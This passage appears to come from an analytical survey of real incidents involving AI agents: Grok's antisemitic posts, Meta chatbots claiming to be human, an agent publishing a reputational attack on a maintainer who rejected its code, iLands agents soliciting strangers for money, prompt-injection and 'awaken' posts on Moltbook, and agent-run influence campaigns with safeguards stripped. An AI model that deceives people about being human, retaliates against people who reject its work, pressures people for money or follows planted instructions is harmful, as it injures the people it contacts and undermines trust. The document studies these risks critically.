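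Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft's research division, apologised two days after the launch. He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked, despite testing Tay with users and adding filters. Users had deliberately dictated the posts, which Microsoft didn't intend. If Tay did learn from its conversations, it was "untrained" in the sense that it kept learning from users' reactions.

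### The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies in public when someone tags it. On 8 July 2025, without anyone dictating its posts, the account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people.

xAI published an explanation four days later. A software update had added some old instructions to the model's input for about 16 hours, and the company said it had identified the lines responsible by experimenting with them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement before its other values and to go along with hateful threads.

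This looks like a misspecified goal. Matching a thread's tone is harmless when people are discussing football but not when they are exchanging slurs, and the instruction didn't distinguish between the two. xAI's explanation is plausible, but it relies on the company's own tests and omits that, days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company evidently wanted Grok to be more provocative, but there is no good evidence that it wanted antisemitism. Grok comes fairly close to a loosely instructed agent, because it had safety training and plenty of instructions but no usable rule for this situation.

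### Meta's companion characters

Meta had detailed rules for its chatbots, but some of those rules permitted harmful behavior. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. According to Reuters, the rules also didn't prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting.

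Reuters also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had cognitive problems after a stroke. "Big sis Billie", a Meta character on Facebook Messenger, flirted with him, assured him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died of his injuries in March 2025. The chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages.

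Meta chose a persona that invited intimacy, put it in the app where people talk to their friends, and wrote rules that let it lie about being human. "Loosely instructed" is therefore the wrong description, even though Meta presumably didn't want anyone to travel to a made-up address and the character could only send messages. The case fits better with the training for engagement that Nie and colleagues described for Meta's later characters, although one conversation can't show whether such training caused the flirting.

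The case also shows the limits of labels, because the character itself contradicted the written notice.

### Agents that attacked people who rejected their work

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a person to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

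Shambaugh wrote on his blog that the agent had tried to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation. He wasn't badly hurt, but he pointed out that such a post could do more harm to someone with a secret to hide. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. That is only an impression, but it suggests that an agent's account of a quarrel can persuade some readers who know that an AI wrote it.

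The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the project as an experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and worked with little supervision. Its personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Nobody can verify this. It is also unclear who wrote each line of the personality file, because OpenClaw agents can usually edit their own.

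If the operator's account is true, this is the clearest example here of a loosely instructed agent harming a particular person. The file could lead to that harm without mentioning revenge. "Don't back down" is reasonable advice for a programmer arguing about code, but the operator set no limits on what the agent could do to the other person. Without a blog, the agent could have followed the same advice only by arguing in the thread.

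A similar dispute followed at Wikipedia. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer editors who had banned it. It stressed that it had chosen its articles' subjects itself and cited verifiable sources. Complaining about a ban is much milder than attacking someone's character, but in both cases volunteers faced a public argument after enforcing a rule. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a more deceptive case, in which an agent used false identities to pressure a maintainer.

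### Agents that needed to earn their tokens

The agents on iLands had a more direct reason to bother people, because they go dormant when they run out of tokens. Reasoning, communicating and using tools all use up tokens, according to PawLogic's announcement of the platform, *iLands launches* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that users can create an agent without programming, and that the agents run on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. These models have therefore generally had safety training, but that training was for a different job.

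In September 2026 these agents sent large numbers of emails to journalists and researchers. Ernie Smith writes in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he received more than a dozen in three days, mostly offering to do his research for about $25. One, from an agent called Leo Ashford, began by correcting a joke on Smith's website. As a freelancer, he found it insulting that software was competing for his work in order to pay for its own computing.

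Koebler (2026) lists other offers in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*. One agent offered to fact-check an article for $20. Another claimed to watch surveillance cameras exposed on the internet and offered to describe what they showed, which could harm people who never received an email. Jeff Sebo, the researcher at New York University, told Koebler that nearly all the messages he received began by mentioning his work on AI consciousness, and that most went on to ask for money. According to Mint, an agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician in Australia, for data about potentially fraudulent research papers. The agent said it was an AI and promised not to share the data, but Barnett refused because he couldn't tell where the data would end up.

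The amounts were small for the recipients but large for the agents. At the average spending of 230 tokens a day, the $20 (20,000 tokens) that one agent wanted from Toby Walsh would have kept it running for

20,000 ÷ 230 ≈ 87 days.

An agent could therefore write to many strangers and still make a profit if one of them paid. Spam makes money the same way, but here nobody had to decide to send it.

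The agents were also active on social networks. In mid-September, the platform claimed that more than 700 of them had their own social media accounts, according to Infobae's *Agentes de inteligencia artificial vinculados a iLands mandan correos* (2026). By 23 October, according to iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*, 5,210 had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X, compared with 77,508 active agents. The two figures may use different definitions, but the increase is large enough that it probably reflects real growth.

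Several administrators of Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers, also received messages. TecnoAndroid's *iLands* describes one from an agent called Ren, which said it was an AI, had existed for a few days and wrote intimate articles about real places. The article presents the friendly tone as a way to get an emotional reaction, even though the agent didn't hide what it was. Ren's message seems harmless on its own, but Mastodon's volunteers have no large moderation team to deal with thousands like it.

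Mastodon administrators had seen something similar before iLands existed. *The future of forums is lies, I guess*, by a server operator who writes as aphyr, describes detailed and plausible applications for accounts that later posted links to market research reports. He suspected an automated commercial campaign. If he was right, someone intended that spam, whereas the owner of an iLands agent may not have known whom it was writing to. Both cases give an administrator about the same amount of work.

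### Whether the iLands emails were a publicity stunt

The emails brought iLands a lot of attention, and many went to people who write about AI for a living, so it is reasonable to suspect a stunt. Kaixin Tang, the platform's founder, denied this when he apologised to Sebo, saying that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company added an unsubscribe option and said it was working to limit how often agents could write and to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

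Some details support him. Sebo received some of his emails within half an hour of each other, which seems more like many agents independently finding the same professor than a planned campaign. Many of the offers were also useless to their recipients. Lijin Chen, the other co-founder, said the company hadn't expected agents to look for research partners.

On the other hand, the company has benefited from the emails and kept promoting them. More than a month after the apology, the iLands home page still featured Pip, an agent that had written to the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for work. The page described how "one careful email" led to a paid commission and a public debate, and linked to posts on X about it. It also featured an agent that had written to the philosopher Toby Ord, and mentioned a "First Paycheck" programme, in which an agent earned $25 from outside the platform for a history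 of a railway tunnel. If that programme began before the emails, the company would find it hard to maintain that it hadn't encouraged them.

On this evidence, a secret order to ask strangers for money seems unlikely and unnecessary. The company gave agents email addresses and a reason to need money, and made it easy to create tens of thousands of agents. Some were bound to ask strangers for money, and the company could then call this an accident or use it as publicity.

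The agents don't seem to have had much success asking strangers for money. Users still buy about 80% of the agents' tokens, Tang told Nature, according to Inc. Russia. This suggests that the person most affected by an agent's stated fear of going dormant may be its owner, who has talked to it for weeks and can pay to keep it running. None of the reports examines this relationship, but an owner is a more promising target for emotional pressure than a professor the agent emails.

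PawLogic also plans to retrain the models on records of agents' real-world activity and its outcomes. At present, a payment changes only an agent's memory, plans and budget. With retraining, pleas that brought in money could become more common among all the agents, which is the incentive described as a danger in the theory of manipulation. Retraining would also move iLands from loosely instructing its agents to training them on users' reactions.

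Rules can prevent some of this behaviour. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces a message he received from an agent. According to the message, the agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and its operator had forbidden it to use the operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human. The agent introduced itself as an AI, but it still wrote to a stranger, because none of the rules it listed covered taking up other people's time.

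### How Moltbook keeps its agents posting

Moltbook, a forum, opened on 28 January 2026. People can watch, but in principle only agents can post. Under the forum's instruction file, each agent should add Moltbook to its timer, or "heartbeat", and follow Moltbook's checklist at every visit. When the security company Zenity Labs examined the checklist for *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, agents were supposed to check their private messages at every visit, look at the feed every few hours and post when they had something to share.

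Zenity Labs gives the usual interval as 30 minutes, but *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, gives it as four hours or more. Both could be correct, because Moltbook has changed its instructions several times and owners can set their own timers.

The timer makes some posts look far more popular than they are. Zenity Labs found that the list of top posts hardly changed, and that some posts had stayed near the top for over 17 days. Agents fetched the same posts again at each visit and could comment every time, while a second upvote from the same agent cancelled its first. Suppose that 100 agents commented on one post at every visit. With 48 visits a day, they would leave

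100 × 48 × 17 = 81,600

comments in 17 days. Some top posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments, which on an ordinary forum would suggest an enormous audience.

The timer may also explain why agents replied so quickly. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that a typical post in the forum's first nine days got its first comment within 16 seconds. At the peak, 10,037 agents were active within 24 hours. If each woke every four hours at a random moment, about 11 would wake in any 16 seconds, so agents could reply this fast without constantly watching the forum. Spam is another likely cause, since Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, often about 12 seconds apart.

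### How many agents Moltbook had

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the other available figures are much lower:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents that Moltbook claimed | 1.5 million |
| Human accounts behind them | about 17,000 |
| Agents in the data of Zhang and colleagues, over nine days | 27,269 |
| Agents active within 24 hours, at the peak | 10,037 |
| Internet addresses that followed links planted by Zenity Labs, in under a week | over 1,000 |

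The claimed total counts registrations. One person could register hundreds of agents, and nothing limited how fast a program could create them, so the total is a poor guide to how many agents ever did anything. The last figure is too low because it includes only agents that happened to see certain posts and followed a link. Counting internet addresses is also an imprecise way to count agents, since several agents can share one address and a single agent can use several.

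Even the accounts that posted weren't all independent. Zhang and colleagues found signs of common control, such as similar names or identical posts, in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of the total. The largest group used 136 names to post the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times.

The posters were not all agents, either. An owner can tell an agent to publish an exact text, and 404 Media, cited by Li, reported that an unsecured database let outsiders post as any agent on the site. Activity rose and fell with the working day in North America and Europe, which Zhang and colleagues take as indirect evidence that people were directing most agents. But agents running on laptops that their owners switch off at night would produce the same pattern.

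### Who was behind the viral posts

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to have developed minds of their own. They discussed their consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and a cryptocurrency linked to the excitement rose by 1,800%. These reactions are probably the forum's largest measured effect on people, and they depended on people believing that nobody had told the agents what to write.

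Li tested that belief using the time between posts. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while an agent that posts when a person tells it to will post irregularly. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of its intervals by their average. An account with intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours scores about 0.1. One with intervals of 0.1, 12, 0.2 and 4.7 hours has the same average but scores more than 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as signs of human involvement.

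Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% fell below 0.5, 36.8% were above 1 and the rest were in between. Li then traced six viral episodes to the accounts that started them. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, since three had irregular timing, one was in the middle range and two had too few posts to classify.

This result alone is too weak to support Li's conclusion that the viral stories were overwhelmingly the work of people. Only four of the six accounts could be classified, which is too few to rule out chance. In a random sample of four accounts from a population in which 36.8% are irregular, at least three would be irregular about one time in seven.

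The measure also has trouble recognising autonomous agents, because a timer fixes when an agent visits but not whether it posts. If an agent has the same independent chance *p* of posting at every visit, its score will on average be around

√(1 − p).

An agent that posts at half its visits would therefore score about 0.7 and fall in the middle range. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. The upper threshold is more defensible, because random skipping wouldn't usually push an account with many posts above 1. An agent could still exceed it without human help if it posted in bursts, for instance when a subject in its instructions became popular.

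Other evidence also supports Li's conclusion. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. People who were directing their agents may have noticed the restart first, which would explain the difference. However, the outage can make a regular agent look irregular. Intervals of 4, 4, 44 and 4 hours give a score of 1.2, so the comparison is convincing only if the calculation leaves out the gap.

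Tracing individual posts gives better evidence. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Together, these findings are a good reason not to treat the viral episodes as examples of what agents do on their own, though they don't show that agents never write such things without help.

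The manifestos were also unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues counted 13,644 posts in favour of humans and 646 against them. They relied on keywords, so sarcastic posts may have been miscounted, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

### Conversations without relationships

Agents on Moltbook mostly didn't form lasting relationships with one another. Such relationships would have made it more plausible that agents could form them with people. Zhang and colleagues found 148,273 pairs of accounts in which at least one had replied to the other, but both had replied in only 4.1% of them. Almost 89% of comments responded to a post instead of to another comment, and no thread went deeper than four levels. In 8% of replies, agents were answering themselves.

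Agents that wrote the most about identity and consciousness interacted with 38% fewer partners than the next most talkative group. This may only mean that some agents mostly posted monologues, though Zhang and colleagues call it a paradox. They conclude that the agents imitated the content of social life without its structure.

The agents' instructions could explain much of the low reciprocity. An agent that fetches the newest posts at each visit will mostly meet strangers, and it will return to an earlier conversation only if its checklist or memory tells it to. The low reciprocity is fairly good evidence that loosely instructed agents don't build relationships by default, but weak evidence that they can't. An operator who wanted an agent to make friends could add an instruction to remember people and reply to them.

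### Whether hostile posts got more attention

Zhang and colleagues also used software to look for attacks, such as attempts to steal data or persuade agents to abandon their safety rules. It flagged about 4% of the content. Attack posts had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for normal posts, and about twice as many comments. The four highest-scoring posts on the site were all attack posts. Several of them were calls for agents to "awaken" or break free from humans, which the researchers classify as social engineering because they manipulate the target instead of using a technical trick.

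If agents really did prefer such posts, a platform that ranked posts by engagement would reward the people who attacked it. But a few extreme scores could have produced the whole difference. If 4% of the 137,485 posts were attacks, there were about 5,500 of them. Two posts with 730,000 points each, as the top two had, would raise the average of that group by

2 × 730,000 ÷ 5,500 ≈ 265 points.

The difference between the two averages is 258. Without those two posts, attack posts might have scored no better than ordinary ones.

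The top scores probably don't measure attention either. A score of 730,000 is about 27 votes for every agent in the data. Some of these votes may have come from registered accounts that never posted. But Moltbook also had a flaw that allowed fake votes, and one of the posts the researchers discuss was about this flaw. A median score for each group would be much more informative than an average.

The replies are better evidence of how agents reacted to attack posts. Seventeen per cent discussed the posts as philosophy, 7.5% warned about them or reported them, and 4.9% went along with them. These figures also depend on software classifying the replies correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training that makes models thoughtful also makes them receptive to manipulation that sounds like philosophy.

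The study by Zenity Labs provides some evidence that agents act on an attack as well as talk about it. In under a week, agents at more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries followed harmless links that the company had planted in posts and that only recorded the visit. Some agents also published their own variations of the posts, which spread the material beyond the company's accounts.

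A stranger can thus influence an agent whose owner has no bad intentions, which matters because many of these agents can read their owners' emails and files. A misled agent could then mislead people who trust it. The study didn't test this, and getting an agent to follow a link is much easier than getting it to deceive its owner.

### What the cases say about frequency

These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. One agent is known to have published an attack on Shambaugh, but nobody has counted how many similar agents were submitting code at the time. One attack among 100 agents would be a far higher rate than one among 100,000.

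Whether harm is reported also depends on who was harmed. The iLands agents wrote to journalists, who can publish articles about the messages they receive, and to academics whom journalists call. Wongbandue's conversation was private and became known because his family shared it with Reuters. Similar conversations may have gone unreported, especially where the person felt ashamed or never learned that the other party was an AI. Journalists also rarely cover uneventful behavior, such as an agent posting a recipe that gets no replies, so the published cases make agents look more dramatic than they usually are.

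Researchers could count Moltbook's posts and accounts, but the posts were mostly addressed to other agents. Estimating how often agents harm people would require the number of agents, the number of people they contacted and some record of what happened next. PawLogic says it keeps a detailed history of every agent's choices and their outcomes, so it could count how many of its agents asked strangers for money, how often they mentioned their own survival, and how many people paid.

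## Influence campaigns run by AI agents

In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that swarms of AI agents could threaten democracy. By September, US officials thought they had found some of the first campaigns in which agents did nearly all the work. Those campaigns were fairly crude, and there is little evidence so far that they changed anyone's opinion.

### How a swarm would create false agreement

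Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm by five properties. Its agents keep their identities and memories over time. They pursue shared objectives but vary their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses. They need very little human oversight, and they can work across several platforms. Older networks of false accounts mostly repeated a message on a fixed schedule to make it look popular.

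Suppose someone wants voters to believe that nearly everybody opposes a new tram line. Their agents join a cycling forum, a parents' group and a page for local shopkeepers. Each agent spends months chatting about ordinary things in its group's style, occasionally complains about the tram, and likes similar complaints. A person who reads two of these groups sees people with little in common reaching the same view, and may conclude that most of the town agrees.

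Agreement like this is good evidence only if people form their views independently. Say that each person has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If ten people independently give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1.

If one person writes all ten answers, the odds are no better than 1.5 to 1. A reader who believes the ten accounts belong to ten different people will be far too confident.

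Much of the warning from Schroeder and colleagues is a forecast, and they call the harms they describe "conditional claims". The evidence they cite includes laboratory studies in which language models changed firmly held beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that language models would absorb them. None of these examples involved a swarm. They cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues to support the claim that agents could infiltrate communities and win followers. They also cite a colour game in which Shirado and Christakis placed three bots among 17 people, to support the claim that such methods could work across a whole network without central control.

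The forecasts go much further. They include agents that run millions of small tests to find the most effective wording, and thousands of personas that harass a politician or journalist until the person withdraws from public life.

Schroeder and colleagues also cite the poor results of Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could help overcome. The agency's narrow audience would explain those results at least as well. Its posts mainly reached people who strongly identified as Republicans, and producing more posts at lower cost wouldn't necessarily have reached anyone else.

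### The New York Times investigation

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents in influence campaigns. The operators built the agents from freely available Chinese models, according to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). Hundreds of agents set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages. US investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

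The choice of model matters because a company such as OpenAI can cut off customers who misuse its service, but nobody can do this to operators who run a model on their own computers. The operators had also removed the models' safeguards against creating false profiles, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. These agents were "untrained" in the sense that someone had undone part of their safety training.

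The most publicly detailed case is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to agents that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The agents commented on posts about Israeli politics ahead of the country's October election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Sellek said the comments were not very successful at increasing engagement.

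In this case, the company bought the accounts, and the agents only had to run them. The failures also raised the cost of each working account, so if the company had paid $1 per account, each working one would have cost $10.

Sellek said the project was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns. The posts on both sides give this some support, because a political client would normally pay for only one side. But someone who just wanted to stir up arguments would also post on both sides. Ynet reports that Sellek thought the company should have told the platforms about the experiment, in hindsight. A Meta spokesperson called the experiment a probable coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and said Meta's automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

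The Israelis who read the comments had no way of knowing about the research purpose, so it made no difference to them even if it was genuine. The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit had the same problem. Sellek's statement that the comments mostly failed calls for some caution, because a company accused of interfering in an election has a good reason to play down its influence.

According to Ynet, Sellek also said the model chose the topics and wrote the text without direct human involvement. If so, IntelEye's agents resembled loosely instructed ones in that the company gave them accounts and a general task, and they took sides in an election without anyone choosing each agent's side.

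### Networks that Meta removed

In August 2026, Meta reported removing a network based in Israel that included 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Meta thinks the network worked for several paying clients. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, the United Kingdom, Togo and Angola. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI service to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, to make the posts look popular and reach more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Before France's municipal elections, the network criticised candidates and spread claims about the "Islamization" of the country.

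This resembles a limited form of synthetic consensus. The fake commenters mostly replied to the network's own posts, whereas the agents in the tram example joined groups that other people had created. One small cluster did post in local Facebook groups, as part of an effort targeting New York's mayoral campaign.

This network is probably separate from IntelEye's. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* treats them as different campaigns, and notes that The New York Times seemed to have no information of its own about the one Meta found. The targets also differ, since IntelEye's agents posted about Israeli politics and Israel isn't among the countries Meta lists.

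The Iranian campaign described in the newspaper is probably the one that Meta removed. Anews reports that it had nearly 80,000 followers, and Meta counted about 79,400 for a network of 35 accounts. Both describe operators who posed as Americans in major cities, posted memes, criticised Republicans and tagged journalists and politicians. The Times of Israel also says that Axios had already reported the newspaper's case, and Axios had based its article on Meta's findings.

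US officials and Meta may be describing the same campaign, but they differ on how much the agents did. US officials said agents ran almost the whole process, while Meta describes people who managed the accounts and used AI for some of the content. Both could be partly right, because the operators may also have had accounts on X or TikTok that Meta couldn't see. But a few people can run 35 accounts by hand, so that number alone isn't evidence of automation.

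The operators also messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these attempts succeeded (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*). Meta called the campaign's reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". According to The Times of Israel, the aim was to change how journalists and politicians judged public opinion. Creating a false consensus for them wouldn't need a mass audience, although the failed requests suggest that it didn't impress many of its targets.

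Among the networks in Meta's August report, the more elaborate uses of AI didn't go with larger followings. These are the figures for the Instagram accounts in five of the networks:

| Network | Accounts | Followers | Followers per account | Use of AI that Meta reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, several target countries | 1,044 | 248,000 | 238 | Automated comments |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 31 | 79,400 | 2,561 | Some of the posts |
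| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 96 | 77,200 | 804 | Images, and videos with invented characters |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 16 | 500 | 31 | Articles for its websites |
| Russia, with an invented think tank | 8 | 200 | 25 | Photos, videos and writings of invented experts |

The Israeli average is low partly because many of the accounts existed only to comment. The Russian network had the most detailed fake personas, with videos of them speaking to the camera, but hardly anyone followed them. Five networks are too few to show that AI makes no difference, but they do show that a convincing persona isn't enough to attract an audience.

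### How much the agents did by themselves

Using AI in a campaign is very different from letting agents run it. Mako (2026), in *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move*, reports that the European Union's diplomatic service found AI tools in one in four of the foreign disinformation operations it detected in 2025. Mako thinks agents will change such operations much more than earlier tools did, but says the technology is still in its early stages.

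Meta describes operators "experimenting" with tools to automate the creation and distribution of content, but says it has not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale. The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta as saying that automated systems can now produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". In Meta's report, that phrase continues "per unit of output". The full phrase means that one person can produce many more posts, without implying that nobody is in charge.

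IntelEye comes closest to the definition of a swarm. According to Sellek, its agents needed little oversight, and Meta says the accounts were on several platforms. The published details don't show that the agents remembered earlier conversations or changed their approach when comments failed. It is also unclear whether they had a shared objective, since they argued for both sides. The Israeli commenting network had a shared objective and varied its text. But Meta describes automated accounts that wrote comments as instructed, much as the fox8 bots probably did on Twitter.

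Companies that make AI models can see some of this activity that platforms can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found nine influence operations, originating in Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions, according to the US radio station WDBO. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and promoted the same political view for a week. A swarm would take much longer, working its way into a community over months or years.

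Some propagandists used Claude for tasks closer to office work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that propagandists for the Iranian state used it to help write the guiding principles of their campaigns and organise the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, also used Claude to write articles. In these examples, AI helped existing propagandists, who still chose the message.

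WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that it may see an operation on Claude "while the operation is still being built", whereas a platform sees it only once posts are circulating. Sharing such information can help, as when Meta found the Russian network with the invented think tank after OpenAI passed on what it knew. But a developer sees only how its own models are used, so Anthropic would have no record of a campaign that ran entirely on DeepSeek. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse.

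Anthropic found much more autonomy in hacking. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents check whether security software recognised its malware. If the software did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. An influence campaign could use the same method, changing how its accounts behave after each suspension until they survive. But a hacker can run security software privately as often as necessary, while a propagandist learns about a platform's defences mainly by losing accounts. Persuasion is even slower to test, because few people say when a post has changed their mind.

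### Russian and Chinese accounts on X

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that accounts on X covertly promoting Russia or China cut their posting by half between 2024 and 2026. The company trained software to find these accounts, which do not admit any official link and are either automated or misrepresent who runs them. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. If agents had made large campaigns easy to run, one would expect the number of accounts and posts to rise.

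Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts seem to have used AI to improve their posts. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The typical pro-Russian account now posts in six languages, up from two in 2024, probably with AI translation. Accounts also post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stop posting for a long stretch each day, as if the owner were asleep.

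Two Six Technologies concludes that operators are not widely using agents to create accounts, and instead reuse old ones for new campaigns. The stable total of active accounts is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because agents could be creating more accounts while X removes them faster. For example, creating 1,000 accounts a month that last eight months each sustains 8,000 active accounts, and so does creating 2,000 a month that last four months.

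The findings also give little evidence of who or what runs the existing accounts. Slower posting and a nightly break could mean that people have replaced scripts, but an agent can follow a sleep schedule too. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users. If so, the agents that do this best may have gone undetected by the company's software, which missed about 17% of inauthentic accounts in tests. About 14% of the accounts it flagged were flagged wrongly. The software also excluded accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, so it would miss many that pose as ordinary voters in another country.

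Two Six Technologies sells this kind of analysis and provides its full report and methods only on request. Because the company benefits from a growing threat, its finding of fewer posts is somewhat more believable. Its claim that operators have become more sophisticated suits its business better. Its results don't contradict the newspaper's, because it studied only one platform and did not look at Iranian or Israeli campaigns.

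### Why more accounts may not mean more influence

A simple way to think about a campaign's influence is to multiply four things:

accounts × posts per account × views per post × effect per view.

Agents make it cheap to increase the first two factors, but the result also depends on the others. In the following invented examples, the effect is the number of people persuaded per million views.

| Campaign | Accounts | Posts per account | Views per post | Persuaded per million views | People persuaded |
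|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small campaign with an audience | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Ten times the accounts, equally popular | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Ten times the accounts, but few readers | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Few readers, but twice as persuasive | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The third campaign writes ten times as many posts as the first but persuades half as many people, which could easily happen if it uses newly bought accounts that nobody follows.

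Views per post may also fall *because* the number of accounts rises. Suppose a campaign's accounts all compete for the attention of the same readers, who will look at a total of V posts from the campaign. Each post then gets V ÷ (accounts × posts per account) views. Multiplying this by the number of posts gives V again, so the influence is

V × effect per view,

however many accounts the campaign has. A larger campaign gains only if it reaches people whom the smaller one missed. Views by other agents don't help either, unless they cause the recommender to show the post to more people, which was the purpose of the "Mother-Child" comments.

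The pro-Russian accounts on X show how much the audience matters. Two Six Technologies found that a typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. At 20 reactions, one of their posts gets as many as 60 to 1,000 typical posts. If all accounts posted equally often, those 15 would get as many reactions as 900 to 15,000 typical accounts, and the upper figure exceeds the number of accounts in the whole pro-Russian network. Some of the reactions came from other inauthentic accounts, so the advantage among real readers may be smaller.

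The popular accounts also posted more original content. In 2026, it appeared in 72% of their posts, compared with 10% for inauthentic accounts in general. Agents could help a campaign write more original posts, but it isn't clear that original content made these accounts popular.

The argument for swarms depends on each view having more effect as the number of accounts rises. Someone might find a complaint about the tram more convincing after seeing it from five apparently unconnected people. This is plausible, but the small experiment that set several agents against one person had mixed results. A test with hidden agents in several communities would be much closer to what Schroeder and colleagues have in mind.

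Harassment doesn't follow the formula, because if a thousand accounts each send one insult to the same journalist, only the journalist has to read them. Cheap accounts are useful for this even if nobody follows them, so harassment by agents could become a danger well before agents are any good at changing public opinion.

### Comparison with campaigns run by people

The clearest difference is in the cost of labour. An iLands agent spent an average of 23 cents a day on computing, and at that rate 1,000 agents would cost about $6,900 a month. The Internet Research Agency's wider project had a monthly budget of over $1.25 million in September 2016. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the agent figure leaves out the accounts, the internet connections that hide an operator's location, and the people who keep the system working, while the Russian budget also paid for campaigns in several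 countries.

AI agents make it cheaper to produce accounts and content in bulk, but a shortage of these was not the main problem for influence campaigns. Large numbers of accounts were already available without agents. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they were old enough to look trustworthy. The Russian campaign Doppelganger produced huge numbers of ads but didn't find much of an audience.

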